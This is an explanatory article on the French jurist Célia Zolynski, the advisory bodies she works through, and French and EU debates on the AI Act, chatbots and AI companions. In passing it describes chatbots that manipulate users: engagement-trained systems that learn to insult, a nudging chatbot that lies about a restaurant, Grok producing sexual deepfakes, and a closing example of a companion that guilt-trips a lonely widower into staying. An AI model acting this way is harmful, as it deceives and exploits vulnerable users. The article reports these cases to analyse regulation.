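# Célia Zolynski on AI regulation, fundamental rights and French ethics bodies

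## Who Célia Zolynski is and which bodies she works through

Célia Zolynski is a French legal scholar and professor of private law at the Sorbonne Law School, part of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University. Her fields are digital law, intellectual property, market law and fundamental freedoms. She has sat on several committees that advise the French state on human rights, digital ethics, data protection and copyright. Much of the work on artificial intelligence that carries her name came from those committees, so it is harder than usual to tell her own opinions from theirs.

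### Career

Zolynski wrote her doctoral thesis on how EU directives enter national law. That subject matters for chatbots because it affects who can still change the rules for them. A directive sets a result and leaves each member state to choose the legal means, so the French parliament has to write a statute and has some freedom in writing it. A regulation applies as written in every member state. The EU chose regulations for both AI and online platforms, so a French body that wants a different rule must persuade EU lawmakers or use whatever discretion the regulation leaves to national authorities. The relation between domestic and EU law remained one of Zolynski's subjects, and her publications on it are highlighted in her biography on the site of the CNCDH, France's national human rights institution.

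Before joining Paris 1, she taught at the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, where she supervised *La gratuité en droit d'auteur* (2017), a doctoral thesis on copyright and works that are free of charge to use. At Paris 1 she co-directs the research department on the law of intangibles (IRJS-DReDIS) and runs a master's degree in creation and digital law.

Zolynski is a full professor. The English page of Polytechnique Insights, a French science magazine, calls her an "associate professor", which mistranslates "professeure agrégée". French law faculties recruit full professors through a national competition called the *agrégation*. The title page of the Versailles thesis already lists her as "Professeur des Universités", the ordinary French title for a full professor.

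Her other post at Paris 1 is closer to policy. She led the project for the university's AI Observatory, which opened on 22 June 2022 with a conference attended by Claire Hédon, the head of France's public ombudsman for rights. The observatory brings together computer scientists, mathematicians, lawyers, historians, philosophers, economists and others. In a press release, Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2022) quoted Zolynski as saying that this mix would contribute to thinking about AI's effects on society and inform the regulation then under negotiation. EU legislators were still working on the AI Act at the time. One of the observatory's three stated aims is to advise policymakers, from local government up to the EU.

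She now co-directs the observatory with the computer scientist Camille Salinesi. In *Sur les voies de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the university announced a monthly podcast with the broadcaster Franceinfo, in which both take part. The first episode covered deepfakes used for blackmail, harassment and smear campaigns, and the guest was a police commander from the French office that investigates crimes against minors.

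### The advisory bodies

None of the bodies below can make or block a rule. Ministers may follow their advice, answer it or leave it in a drawer.

The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH) has the broadest remit of these bodies. It advises the government and Parliament on human rights and humanitarian law, at their request or on its own initiative, and monitors whether France keeps its international commitments. According to its call for new members, *Appel à candidature* (2026), it has 64 seats: thirty for people chosen for their expertise, thirty for associations and trade unions, and four for members who sit by right of office. The Prime Minister appoints the first sixty, who serve without pay, under the supervision of the heads of France's three highest courts.

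Zolynski held one of the thirty expert seats. She was serving in January 2026, but the four-year term of both colleges ended on 11 November 2026, and members who want to continue need a new appointment from the Prime Minister.

The CNCDH's rules of procedure, the *Règlement intérieur* (2026), help readers interpret anything it publishes on AI. Under these rules, which it adopted in April 2026, a sub-commission drafts a text and a rapporteur presents it to the plenary assembly. Members can table amendments up to 48 hours beforehand. The assembly then votes by show of hands on the amendments and the whole text, and decides by a majority of the votes cast. The quorum is the first whole number above a third of the membership, or 22 when there are 64 members, so in principle a dozen votes can carry an opinion. The CNCDH publishes the result of the vote with the text, so readers can check how broad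 the support was. Dissenters have five working days to submit a minority opinion, which the CNCDH annexes if more than 15% of members sign it, meaning at least ten people when every seat is full.

These rules are newer than the CNCDH's 2022 opinion on AI, but the earlier ones were much the same. The version of the Prime Minister's *Décret n°2007-1137 du 26 juillet 2007* (2007) in force in March 2022 already required a majority in plenary, publication of the vote and a place for minority opinions with 15% support.

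A CNCDH opinion appears in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, but binds nobody. It is unclear how seriously governments take these opinions. In 2010 the CNCDH complained that they rarely drew a reply and that the replies were often mere acknowledgements of receipt. The member of parliament Bousquet raised the complaint with the Prime Minister in *Question écrite n° 95681* and reminded him that his own 2007 circular had told ministers to respond. That evidence is old, and the CNCDH now lists official responses in its annual report, though a response does not necessarily lead to a change in the law.

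France has had two successive national committees on digital ethics, and biographies of Zolynski often mix them up. The first was the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN). According to *Regards croisés sur deux années de réflexion du CNPEN*, by three of its members, Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, the Prime Minister set it up as an experiment to prepare for a permanent committee, and it first met in December 2019. It worked under the CCNE, France's long-standing bioethics committee, and adopted opinions on subjects such as chatbots and generative AI. Zolynski was a member and led the drafting of its 2024 opinion on the metaverse with the computer scientists Pascal Guitton and Serena Villata.

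The permanent committee is the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNE-N). The government created it by decree on 23 May 2024, and CCNE (2024) presented France as the first nation with such a committee. Its task is to study the ethical questions raised by digital science and its uses, and to publish opinions, recommendations and reference documents, on its own initiative or at the request of public authorities. These are also only advisory.

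The computer scientist Claude Kirchner became president of the CCNEN (also written CCNE-N) in February 2025, and the other members followed in September. The *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025), printed in the *Journal officiel*, lists Zolynski among seven experts proposed by ministers, in her case the culture minister. The choice shows that the culture ministry saw her expertise as relevant to its field, but it does not make her the ministry's delegate, and the committee describes itself as independent (CCNEN, 2025). Some sources still list her only under the CNPEN. The speakers' biographies in Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026), the programme of a conference held on 19 January 2026, give her affiliation as the CCNE-N.

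The same programme lists her as a member of two more specialised bodies. One is the foresight committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The committee is a group of outside experts who discuss where technologies and their uses are heading, and it has no part in the CNIL's work of investigating and fining companies. The other is the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), which advises the culture minister on copyright. She sits on it as a qualified expert. The CSPLA usually gives a question to one or more named people, who investigate and sign a report. The conclusions are the signatories' own, and neither the council nor the minister has to adopt them.

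She was a member of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), a council that advised the government on digital policy, from February 2016 to December 2017. According to CNNum (2018), the college that took office the following year had thirty unpaid members, appointed in a personal capacity by the Prime Minister. The council's published advice was not binding. Around the same period she also belonged to CERNA, a commission on research ethics in digital science, and to TransAlgo, a project on the transparency of algorithms run by the national computing institute Inria. An undated CCNE entry on the ethics committees' website also lists her as a member of the education ministry's ethics committee for educational data.

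### Telling her views from a committee's

Articles, interviews and testimony under Zolynski's own name give her views. She also shares the views in texts she signs with a few others, such as her 2024 book on the attention economy, but no one can say which sentences are hers. An opinion is the position of the body that adopted it, although a good deal of secondary writing credits committee members with everything their committees publish. Her involvement in an opinion can vary greatly, and its opening or closing pages usually show whether she was rapporteur, belonged to the working group or was simply a member at the time.

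Under the CNCDH's rules, every member keeps complete freedom of opinion, but cannot commit the institution by expressing it unless its leadership has given an express mandate or the member has first consulted the secretariat. Nor can the CNCDH's opinions be safely attributed to individual members, because debates and working papers are confidential and published vote results give only totals. Outsiders cannot tell whether a particular member voted against an opinion or abstained, unless the member dissented publicly by signing an annexed minority opinion.

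A text for which she was rapporteur is much better evidence of her views, since a rapporteur works on the draft and then has to defend it before the plenary. But under the CNCDH's rules, staff members draft alongside the rapporteur, the sub-commission settles the version that goes forward, and the plenary can still amend it. It seems reasonable to conclude that a rapporteur shaped the argument and found the result acceptable, but treating each recommendation as her personal proposal would go too far.

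These bodies also share members. Zolynski opened the January 2026 conference with Magali Lafourcade, the CNCDH's secretary general. Kirchner chaired the afternoon, and two of the keynote speakers, Villata and the physicist Alexei Grinbaum, sit with Zolynski on the CCNE-N. Kirchner also sits on the CNIL's foresight committee. None of this is improper, and it is probably unavoidable in a field with few specialists. But when the CNCDH and a digital ethics committee recommend similar things, their agreement counts for less than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

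### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. The CNIL's *Règlement IA*, a one-page chart, shows four tiers of risk. The top tier consists of prohibited practices, among them social scoring, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, certain forms of predictive policing and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes was added later, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) announced that it was taking effect that month. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or serve law enforcement. Providers may sell these systems but will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and make human oversight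 possible. The third tier requires transparency, so chatbot users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic content must be marked. All other uses count as minimal risk and face almost no new obligations. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie products such as ChatGPT, because they are hard to classify by use when the same model can write a poem or screen a job application. All providers of these models must supply documentation and meet some transparency requirements, with certain exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

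The Digital Services Act (DSA), EU Regulation 2022/2065, sets duties for services that carry other people's content, depending on the type and size of the service. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it must offer a way to report such material and must act once it knows about it. No authority may require a service to monitor everything its users post. Online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces must also give users reasons when they remove content, handle complaints, disclose the main criteria they use to recommend posts, and avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces. Platforms open to minors must protect minors' privacy and safety to a high standard and may not show them advertising based on profiling. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must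 assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights and to minors, act to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission supervises this group and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities oversee most other services, and in France the coordinating authority is Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator.

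## Fundamental rights and the EU AI Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The CNCDH's plenary unanimously adopted its *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* on 7 April 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. The CNCDH had taken up the subject on its own initiative. It addressed its nineteen recommendations to France, which had a say in the negotiations as a member state.

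### What the CNCDH asked for

The CNCDH wanted binding law because companies' ethics guides and UNESCO's newly adopted recommendation on AI ethics relied on goodwill. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was binding, but it covers only personal data, and many AI systems run on data that identify nobody. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex or religion, but an algorithm can sort them into groups that no statute covers. The CNCDH borrowed an example from the CNIL in which dog owners in the Paris region, aged 35 to 40, who exercise at least twice a week might pay a different price for health insurance.

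In its press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022), the CNCDH described the EU proposal as a move in the right direction with insufficient guarantees for fundamental rights. Its main objection was to the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission would draw up this list in advance, and adding to it could take six months. The CNCDH expected technology to outrun it. A system that learns can also develop risks that its designers never saw, as Microsoft found in 2016 when hostile users taught its chatbot to post racist abuse. Above all, the draft placed most duties on the supplier and few on the organisation that put the system to use. (The 2022 texts call that organisation the "user", and the final Act calls it the "deployer".)

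The CNCDH recommended banning social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, remote biometric identification in public places, emotion recognition, and interfaces that manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It allowed exceptions, such as emotion recognition that helps people with disabilities to learn. It recommended only further reflection on the use of AI in courts, although it doubted that judges with heavy workloads would resist a machine's suggestion.

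For everything else, the CNCDH proposed that the deployer assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system. The assessment would state the purpose, name the rights at stake, and consider whether the system was necessary, suited to the task and proportionate. The level of consultation would depend on the result. If a system affected people's rights, the deployer would have to consult staff representatives and associations of service users. For leave-management software, consultation would be optional, and for the lowest level of risk the deployer would only have to share the assessment on request. Monitoring would continue while the system was in use.

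On human control, the CNCDH recommended that anyone who checks an algorithm's result be trained in the algorithm's limits and face no extra formalities for departing from the result. Otherwise, it would always be easier to agree with the algorithm. The CNCDH also recommended that users of public services always be able to reach a human being, and it called for a right to configure AI systems, which it had first proposed for social networks.

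Finally, people should always know when they are dealing with an AI system or an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. They should be able to have a human review any decision with significant consequences, even if the algorithm played only a part in it. French public authorities already had to explain algorithmic decisions on request, with many exceptions, and the CNCDH suggested considering the same duty for banks, insurers and social networks.

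Zolynski belonged to the CNCDH when it adopted the opinion. The CNCDH's *Rapport de mandature 2019* (2022) lists her among its qualified experts, with her name misspelled as "Zolinsky". The opinion does not name its rapporteur, so it does not show whether she drafted it. The vote was unanimous, but the published result does not record who attended, so it does not show whether she supported the text. The experts who gave evidence included Kirchner, Villata and Grinbaum, who now sit with her on the CCNE-N. Her remark at the opening of Paris 1's AI Observatory, two months after the opinion, was about informing the coming regulation and did not assess the risk-based approach.

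### The case for regulating by risk

The European Commission modelled the Act on product-safety law. In 2020 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the checks she wanted for AI with those for cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys (quoted in De Cooman, 2024). A toy maker has to meet essential safety requirements before selling a toy in the EU, usually by following technical standards, and has to mark the toy "CE" to declare that it complies. Inspectors can later take unsafe toys off the market without parents having to sue. *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) describes the same system in the AI Act, including technical standards, the CE mark and national market surveillance authorities.

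Supporters also value the approach because it imposes no special rules on most software, such as spam filters and video games. Nevejans (2024) explains that the EU can concentrate on a limited number of high-risk systems and so try to balance protecting people with encouraging companies to innovate. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission similarly wrote of preserving the EU's technological lead while respecting fundamental rights. A published list also gives companies some certainty. Under the CNCDH's plan, every business that bought an AI tool would have had to analyse the tool's effect on fundamental rights, which a small business, such as a bakery with twelve employees, is not well placed to do.

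The CNCDH made one of the better arguments for checking systems in advance. It observed that algorithmic discrimination is much easier to see across a group than in a single case. When software rejects a woman's job application, she has no way of knowing that it also rejected most other women, so a right to complain is of little use to her.

The dispute is therefore about whether a risk category can replace a right that an individual can invoke. The provider of a high-risk system has duties that a public authority enforces. If the authority does nothing, or if the system was never listed as high-risk, the category does not help the person affected. Ho-Dac notes that the Act leaves private legal action to other legislation, and refers to a proposed directive on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

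The "risk-based" and "rights-based" approaches overlap. The CNCDH accepted grading by risk, since its own consultation scheme had three levels, but it objected to the Commission doing the grading centrally and in advance, when the danger depends on how and where an organisation uses the system. That objection seems right for software with many uses, and less important for something like live facial recognition, where the danger is fairly clear beforehand. Advance checks and individual rights also deal with different failures, so including one is not a good reason to leave out the other.

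### The final negotiations

By late 2023 the politics had become harder for the CNCDH. The CSNP (2024), a French parliamentary commission on digital affairs, described a split, sharpened by the arrival of generative AI for the general public, between supporters of very strong protection for individual rights and supporters of minimal rules. Writing for the CFDT trade union, Mathieu (2023) complained in *N'opposons pas l'innovation et l'indispensable régulation* that France was increasingly setting innovation against regulation, and pointed out that the draft created no new rights.

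That December, days before the political agreement on the Act, the CNCDH issued a joint call with the Defender of Rights, France's public ombudsman. Indecosa's *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023) reproduces its four demands:

- a ban on predictive policing and on biometric systems that identify people in public, sort them into categories or claim to recognise their emotions;
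- individual and collective rights of complaint to the national authorities and the EU's new AI Office;
- the European Parliament's version of the fundamental rights impact assessment;
- independent oversight of large general-purpose models ("foundation models"), in place of codes of conduct and self-regulation.

The call drew on a longer statement from the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), which represent more than sixty public authorities. The CNCDH's 2022 opinion had criticised the fixed list of high-risk uses, but the networks now defended it. Negotiators wanted to let providers exempt their own listed systems by deciding that they posed no significant risk. The networks evidently preferred a rigid list to this exemption because they feared that developers would play down risks to escape scrutiny.

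The exemption they opposed became Article 6(3), and Ho-Dac asks whether legislators needed to give providers so much latitude. The Act does more to meet the demand for oversight of large models, since it places binding duties on their providers and lets the AI Office investigate and fine them. It also includes a weak form of the right of complaint.

### Facial recognition in a public square

Suppose police run live facial recognition in the square outside a station. The software mistakes a woman for a wanted suspect, and officers stop her.

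The CNCDH recommended letting the police use such a system only where strictly necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or to vital infrastructure. In its reasoning, it also accepted targeted searches for victims of crime, such as missing children, but it left this exception out of the recommendation itself. Looking for an ordinary suspect would be illegal. The CNCDH worried that people who feel watched will stay away from demonstrations. It saw the same deterrent effect when police search recorded footage afterwards, so it included those searches in its proposed ban, which was not limited to the police. It also warned that software trained mainly on white faces makes more mistakes with black people.

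The adopted Act is more permissive. Article 5 prohibits live identification by law enforcement in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating people suspected of serious crimes. The 2021 draft had allowed searches for suspects in more than thirty types of offence, an exception that the CNCDH found particularly worrying. The final list has sixteen, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state has to pass a law before its police can use any of the exceptions. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when the police must request approval within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage is classed as high-risk but is legal under certain conditions. The prohibition doesn't cover a shop that scans its customers, although the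 GDPR restricts what the shop can do.

The case for these exceptions is that a kidnapper or murderer at large also threatens other people's rights, and that a judge can weigh one threat against the other. Ho-Dac is less comfortable with the result, writing that all the Article 5 prohibitions come with conditions, that exceptions often narrow them further, and that the member states secured a large exception for law enforcement.

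The Act's one useful guarantee for the woman in the square is that the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for her based solely on the software's match. If she suspects the use was illegal, she can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority. For police uses, this should be the data protection authority, which in France is the CNIL. It must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a ruling or compensation. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million, or 7% of worldwide turnover for a company, but none of that money goes to her, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but a five-minute identity check probably would not qualify. Her better options are the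 older remedies of a complaint or lawsuit under data protection law, or an ordinary claim against the state.

The CNCDH's individual rights would have improved her position somewhat, because the police would have had to tell her about the system and explain the match. But a later review does not undo a street stop. The stricter ban, which is itself a category that legislators define in advance, would have given her real protection. It would also have protected the thousands of people whom the cameras scanned without a match, and who will probably never learn that they were scanned.

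### Other recommendations and the adopted text

The table compares five other requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| CNCDH, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban social scoring by public authorities and companies | Article 5 covers both, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Ban emotion recognition unless it strengthens people's autonomy or rights | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
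| Require deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights | Article 27 requires this of public bodies and some private ones, for most high-risk uses |
| Consult staff and other affected people before riskier uses | Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work |
| Guarantee human review of significant decisions that rest even partly on an algorithm | Article 86 guarantees an explanation of some decisions, without a review |

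The clearest gain is the wider ban on social scoring, which in the 2021 draft had covered only public authorities. The CNCDH can take little credit for this change, because the EU's data protection authorities had asked for it in 2021, and the CNCDH's opinion cites them.

Ho-Dac welcomes Article 27, which she attributes to pressure from the European Parliament, but considers its scope narrow. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that sorts job applications with AI does not have to carry out the assessment Article 27 requires, although recruitment is on the high-risk list. Equinet and ENNHRI had warned against exempting the private sector, which they considered as great a source of AI discrimination as the state.

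The Article 27 assessment also differs from the CNCDH's model in content. A deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may suffer harm, how humans will supervise the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority. It does not have to show that the system is necessary or proportionate, which was central to the CNCDH's model, so it can complete the assessment without asking whether it should use AI for the task.

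The Act is weakest on consultation. Chagny (2025), in *Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*, finds that the Act grants few rights to staff representatives because legislators did not design it for the workplace. She thinks representatives can still use its provisions on information and training, together with the GDPR. The GDPR also fills part of the gap on human review, but mainly for fully automated decisions. Its protection may not apply when an official approves an algorithm's suggestion, a situation the CNCDH had wanted to cover.

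### The digital omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the "digital omnibus". Pingen (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, says its purpose is to make the Act simpler to implement and to reduce burdens. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) adds the aim of making EU companies more competitive. The Act also relies on technical standards to specify its general requirements, and these were late. The Commission argued that companies should not have to comply before they had them.

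Pingen reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported easing the administrative load, provided that simplification did not weaken fundamental rights. The French Senate observed that some of the changes went beyond simplification.

In one of the disputed changes, the Commission proposed to drop the 2024 Act's requirement that providers using the Article 6(3) exemption enter their systems in a public register. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals objected that this would weaken enforcement and save companies very little. Without the register, outsiders would have trouble finding out which companies had exempted themselves. An open letter that EDRi (2026) published in April added that the negotiating positions seriously weakened the oversight powers of fundamental rights bodies.

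The CNCDH raised its own concerns through the *Equinet-ENNHRI Statement on the Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposals on AI* (2026), but it did not oppose everything in the package. After users of Grok, the assistant on the platform X, generated sexual deepfakes, Parliament and the Council both proposed banning AI systems that produce them. The CNCDH welcomed the idea in a press release of 23 April, *Projet de prohibition des deepfakes sexuels au niveau de l’UE* (2026), and asked negotiators to word the ban carefully. It wanted the ban to cover every generative system, including general assistants, and to make providers take effective measures against sexual images of minors. For images of adults, the provider would have to obtain the explicit consent of the person shown before generating the image, and a line about consent in the terms of use would not be enough. The CNCDH also wanted to ban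 child abuse images that depict no real child, with an exception for plainly artistic or educational work.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amendments have been in force since July. High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment and policing now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The ban on nudification apps began to apply this month. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law acknowledged in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that legislators had rejected some of the most dangerous changes, but still saw a rollback of rights. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint in *The AI Omnibus* and objects that the EU reopened the law before some of its main safeguards had started to apply.

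In June the CNCDH took a firmer line in another unanimous opinion. Its *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026) calls for stronger rules and a refusal to give in to the "logique de dérégulation" now at work. The word "deregulation" fits some parts of the omnibus better than others. The omnibus postpones the high-risk duties without removing them, and its new prohibition adds regulation. But delay does more harm in a law that protects people mainly through duties on companies, because the law gives those people little else to rely on in the meantime. The Article 5 limits on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025 and are unaffected. The rules on searching recorded footage are postponed, as are most Article 27 assessments. Until December 2027, an applicant rejected by a recruitment system has to rely mostly on data protection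 and discrimination law, which the CNCDH found insufficient in 2022.

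## Chatbots, generative AI, AI companions and copyright

The AI Act requires little of ordinary chatbots beyond ensuring that users know they are talking to a machine. In a 2021 opinion that Zolynski helped prepare, the CNPEN, France's pilot committee on digital ethics, had already doubted that this would be enough. In January 2026, she opened a conference on AI companions, which are systems designed for social and emotional interaction with users.

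### Opinion 3 on chatbots

The CNPEN unanimously adopted *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents*, known as Opinion 3, in September 2021, after the Prime Minister asked for the work in 2019. Its co-rapporteurs were the computer scientist Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum. Zolynski was one of seven people in the working group, so the opinion is better evidence of her views than a text she only voted on. She may have written the legal passages, such as those on consent and fraud, but the opinion does not attribute them to her.

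People readily attribute thoughts, feelings and intentions to anything that talks to them, and the CNPEN considered this unavoidable. One of the committee's examples is a young Canadian who used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to imitate his dead girlfriend. He felt that the system perceived emotions, even though he had set it up himself. The committee concluded that telling users they are talking to a machine weakens this tendency but does not remove it.

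The CNPEN did not want to strip chatbots of every human trait, though. Some medical chatbots work partly because patients respond to them as they would to a nurse, and a program that can repeat an instruction any number of times is useful in teaching autistic children. The CNPEN wanted developers to set limits for each application. It insisted that users should never see a chatbot as a responsible person, because responsibility belongs to the people who make and use it.

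Its discussion of manipulation covers misleading information and nudging, or steering people towards a choice without forbidding the others. In one example, a chatbot refuses to order fast food for a user who has not exercised enough. The developer must decide whether the chatbot should claim that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical advice. The committee accepted that influence is less objectionable when users share its goal, but still considered manipulation a moral problem, even when useful. It recommended that manufacturers who build in a capacity to influence behaviour tell users about it and obtain their consent, which users could withdraw at any time.

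The CNPEN also noticed a commercial pressure that matters more now than it did then. Developers often measured a chatbot's success by how willing people were to keep talking to it, and a system trained to maximise that measure may learn unpleasant ways of raising it, such as insulting people if they tend to answer insults.

The committee expected these effects to be strongest in vulnerable people. Some patients find it easier to trust a chatbot than a psychiatrist because they do not feel judged, so they may reveal more to it and be less likely to question what it says. The CNPEN wanted medical chatbots designed to discourage excessive trust and to make clear that they are not doctors. It asked public authorities to regulate chatbots in toys according to their effect on children's language and emotional development. For chatbots connected to devices such as heart-rate monitors, it asked designers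 to study the risk of dependency.

The opinion ends with ten design principles. Developers should look for ethical problems during design and test their solutions in realistic conditions. The chatbot should state its purpose, and users should know what data it collects and whether it profiles them. Auditors and courts should have access to the chatbot's architecture, data and dialogue strategies when necessary. The principle most relevant to AI companions is that developers should use "affective computing", technology that detects or simulates emotion, only as far as the chatbot's purpose requires.

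Claude Kirchner, who directed the CNPEN, told Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Chatbots en santé* that the aim was to "créer un standard". The opinion is too vague to serve as a standard, because it gives no test for how much simulated empathy a given purpose requires, and almost any company could claim to comply. It has had some standing among researchers. The Comité d'éthique du CNRS (2024), the ethics committee of France's national research centre, cited the CNPEN's work among texts that clarify the subject well.

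### Opinion 7 on generative AI

In 2021, most chatbots followed strategies that their developers had fixed in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked the CNPEN for an opinion on generative AI. The committee adopted Opinion 7, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), in plenary on 30 June.

Zolynski had a smaller part in Opinion 7. Devillers, Grinbaum and the roboticist Raja Chatila were co-rapporteurs, and the working group had four other members. The annex lists her only among seven people who "also contributed" and does not describe their contributions, so the opinion is weak evidence of what she thinks.

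#### Truth, manipulation and human qualities

Language models learn statistical relations between tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then generate likely continuations. The CNPEN argues that nothing in this process connects the words to the world, so the same process produces both true and false sentences. In its account, readers supply the meaning, and fluent prose leads them to believe more than they should. The committee reproduced a conversation in which LaMDA, a Google model, correctly denied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then stated a few questions later that he had brought back lunar rock. Such errors may not matter in a poem, but they could be disastrous in advice on a critical decision.

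The technical descriptions are out of date. The CNPEN wrote that foundation models, because of how they are built, give no references, and it treated the few systems that did as special cases. Assistants now routinely search the web and link to what they find. The CNPEN also called artificial general intelligence an unattainable horizon that helped companies avoid concrete questions, a judgement that has held up poorly. Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute whether language models have any grasp of meaning. The practical warning holds either way, because a fluent answer can be wrong and a reader may have no easy way to check it.

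The committee's second argument was that generated text can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Designers cannot foresee every output, and the machine cannot be held responsible for any of them. A confident first-person style can make users feel incompetent by comparison. An illusion of empathy can lead them to reveal intimate details or a company's secrets, and poorly grounded advice can aggravate an existing psychological condition. "Manipulation" is a stretch for harm that nobody planned, but the worry about responsibility is serious, and the CNPEN was not quite consistent about it. In its press release, it held the designer responsible for errors, but in the opinion itself it divided responsibility case by case between the user and everyone in the supply chain.

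The CNPEN wanted longer generated texts to carry a watermark to keep human and machine writing distinct, partly so that people could find out who is responsible. Such a watermark slightly skews the model's choice among likely tokens, in a pattern that software can detect but readers do not notice. It has to survive attempts to erase it, and one detector should work on text from every company's models. The committee admitted that these two requirements are hard to reconcile and that no watermark is fully reliable, but it still wanted the law to require watermarks.

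Opinion 7 also extends the earlier discussion of human qualities attributed to machines. Users may believe that a model has knowledge or emotions, or that it is kind and caring. The last belief worried the CNPEN most, because people who see moral qualities in a machine may then hold it responsible.

#### The recommendations

Ten recommendations concern design and research. Besides watermarks, the CNPEN asked developers to choose good training sources, publish the results of bias tests, and have models tested for dangerous behaviour before release. It wanted filters that make users less likely to attribute human qualities to chatbots, but it also warned developers against controlling their models too much and altering the generated language more than necessary. These requests conflict, because a filter that removes every "I understand how you feel" changes the language a good deal. The CNPEN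 does not explain in the opinion how to choose between them.

The other twelve concern governance and law. They include a national research and training centre on AI and society, studies before schools adopt generative AI, and conditions on the open release of models. The CNPEN wanted the AI Act to treat generative systems and foundation models on the market as high-risk, but legislators gave general-purpose models their own rules. It also wanted the law to hold liable both the suppliers of foundation models and the companies that build applications on them. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, goes part of the way by covering software and including medically recognised psychological harm. The Commission withdrew the separate proposed directive on AI liability, which the CNPEN had expected to strengthen users' protection considerably.

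### From chatbots to companions

The CNPEN considered AI companions from the start. Its Opinion 3 describes Azuma Hikari, a hologram that the Japanese company Gatebox sold as a "virtual girlfriend". The hologram could converse, send text messages and switch on the lights. The committee warned that attachment to such a product could become emotional dependence, particularly in children. It also accepted that a chatbot could make up for a lack of company or help someone respond to trauma.

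According to the programme from Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, the morning of the 19 January 2026 conference covered what AI companions are, how people use them, how companies make money from them, and the ethics of their design. In the afternoon, Zolynski spoke on regulation in France and the EU with Karine Favro, a professor of public law, and Jean Cattan, the former secretary general of the CNNum. Olivier Sylvain of Fordham Law School covered the United States, and Catherine Régis of the University of Montreal gave a keynote on therapeutic uses. A final panel included officials from the CNIL, Arcom and the telecoms regulator Arcep, together with a child-protection group. The line-up suggests that responsibility for AI companions in France is split among several regulators.

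The programme gives the title of Zolynski's session but no summary, and no recording or paper from it seems to be public. The available record of the session therefore doesn't show what she wants the law to do about AI companions.

### What Articles 5 and 50 cover

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits two kinds of manipulation. The first uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. In both cases, the system must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibition can apply even if the company did not intend the distortion. The 2021 draft that the CNPEN discussed was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable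 groups, and only physical or psychological harm.

Article 50 has applied since August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn, by the start of the first conversation, that they are dealing with an AI system. There are exceptions for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person and for some systems used against crime. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable way as far as technically feasible, which is close to what the CNPEN wanted from watermarks. The digital omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply with the marking rule.

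A retired widower, for example, might pay a monthly fee for an AI companion that he installed himself and knows is software. Whenever he tries to stop for the night, it generates a message about how lonely it will be, and he stays another hour.

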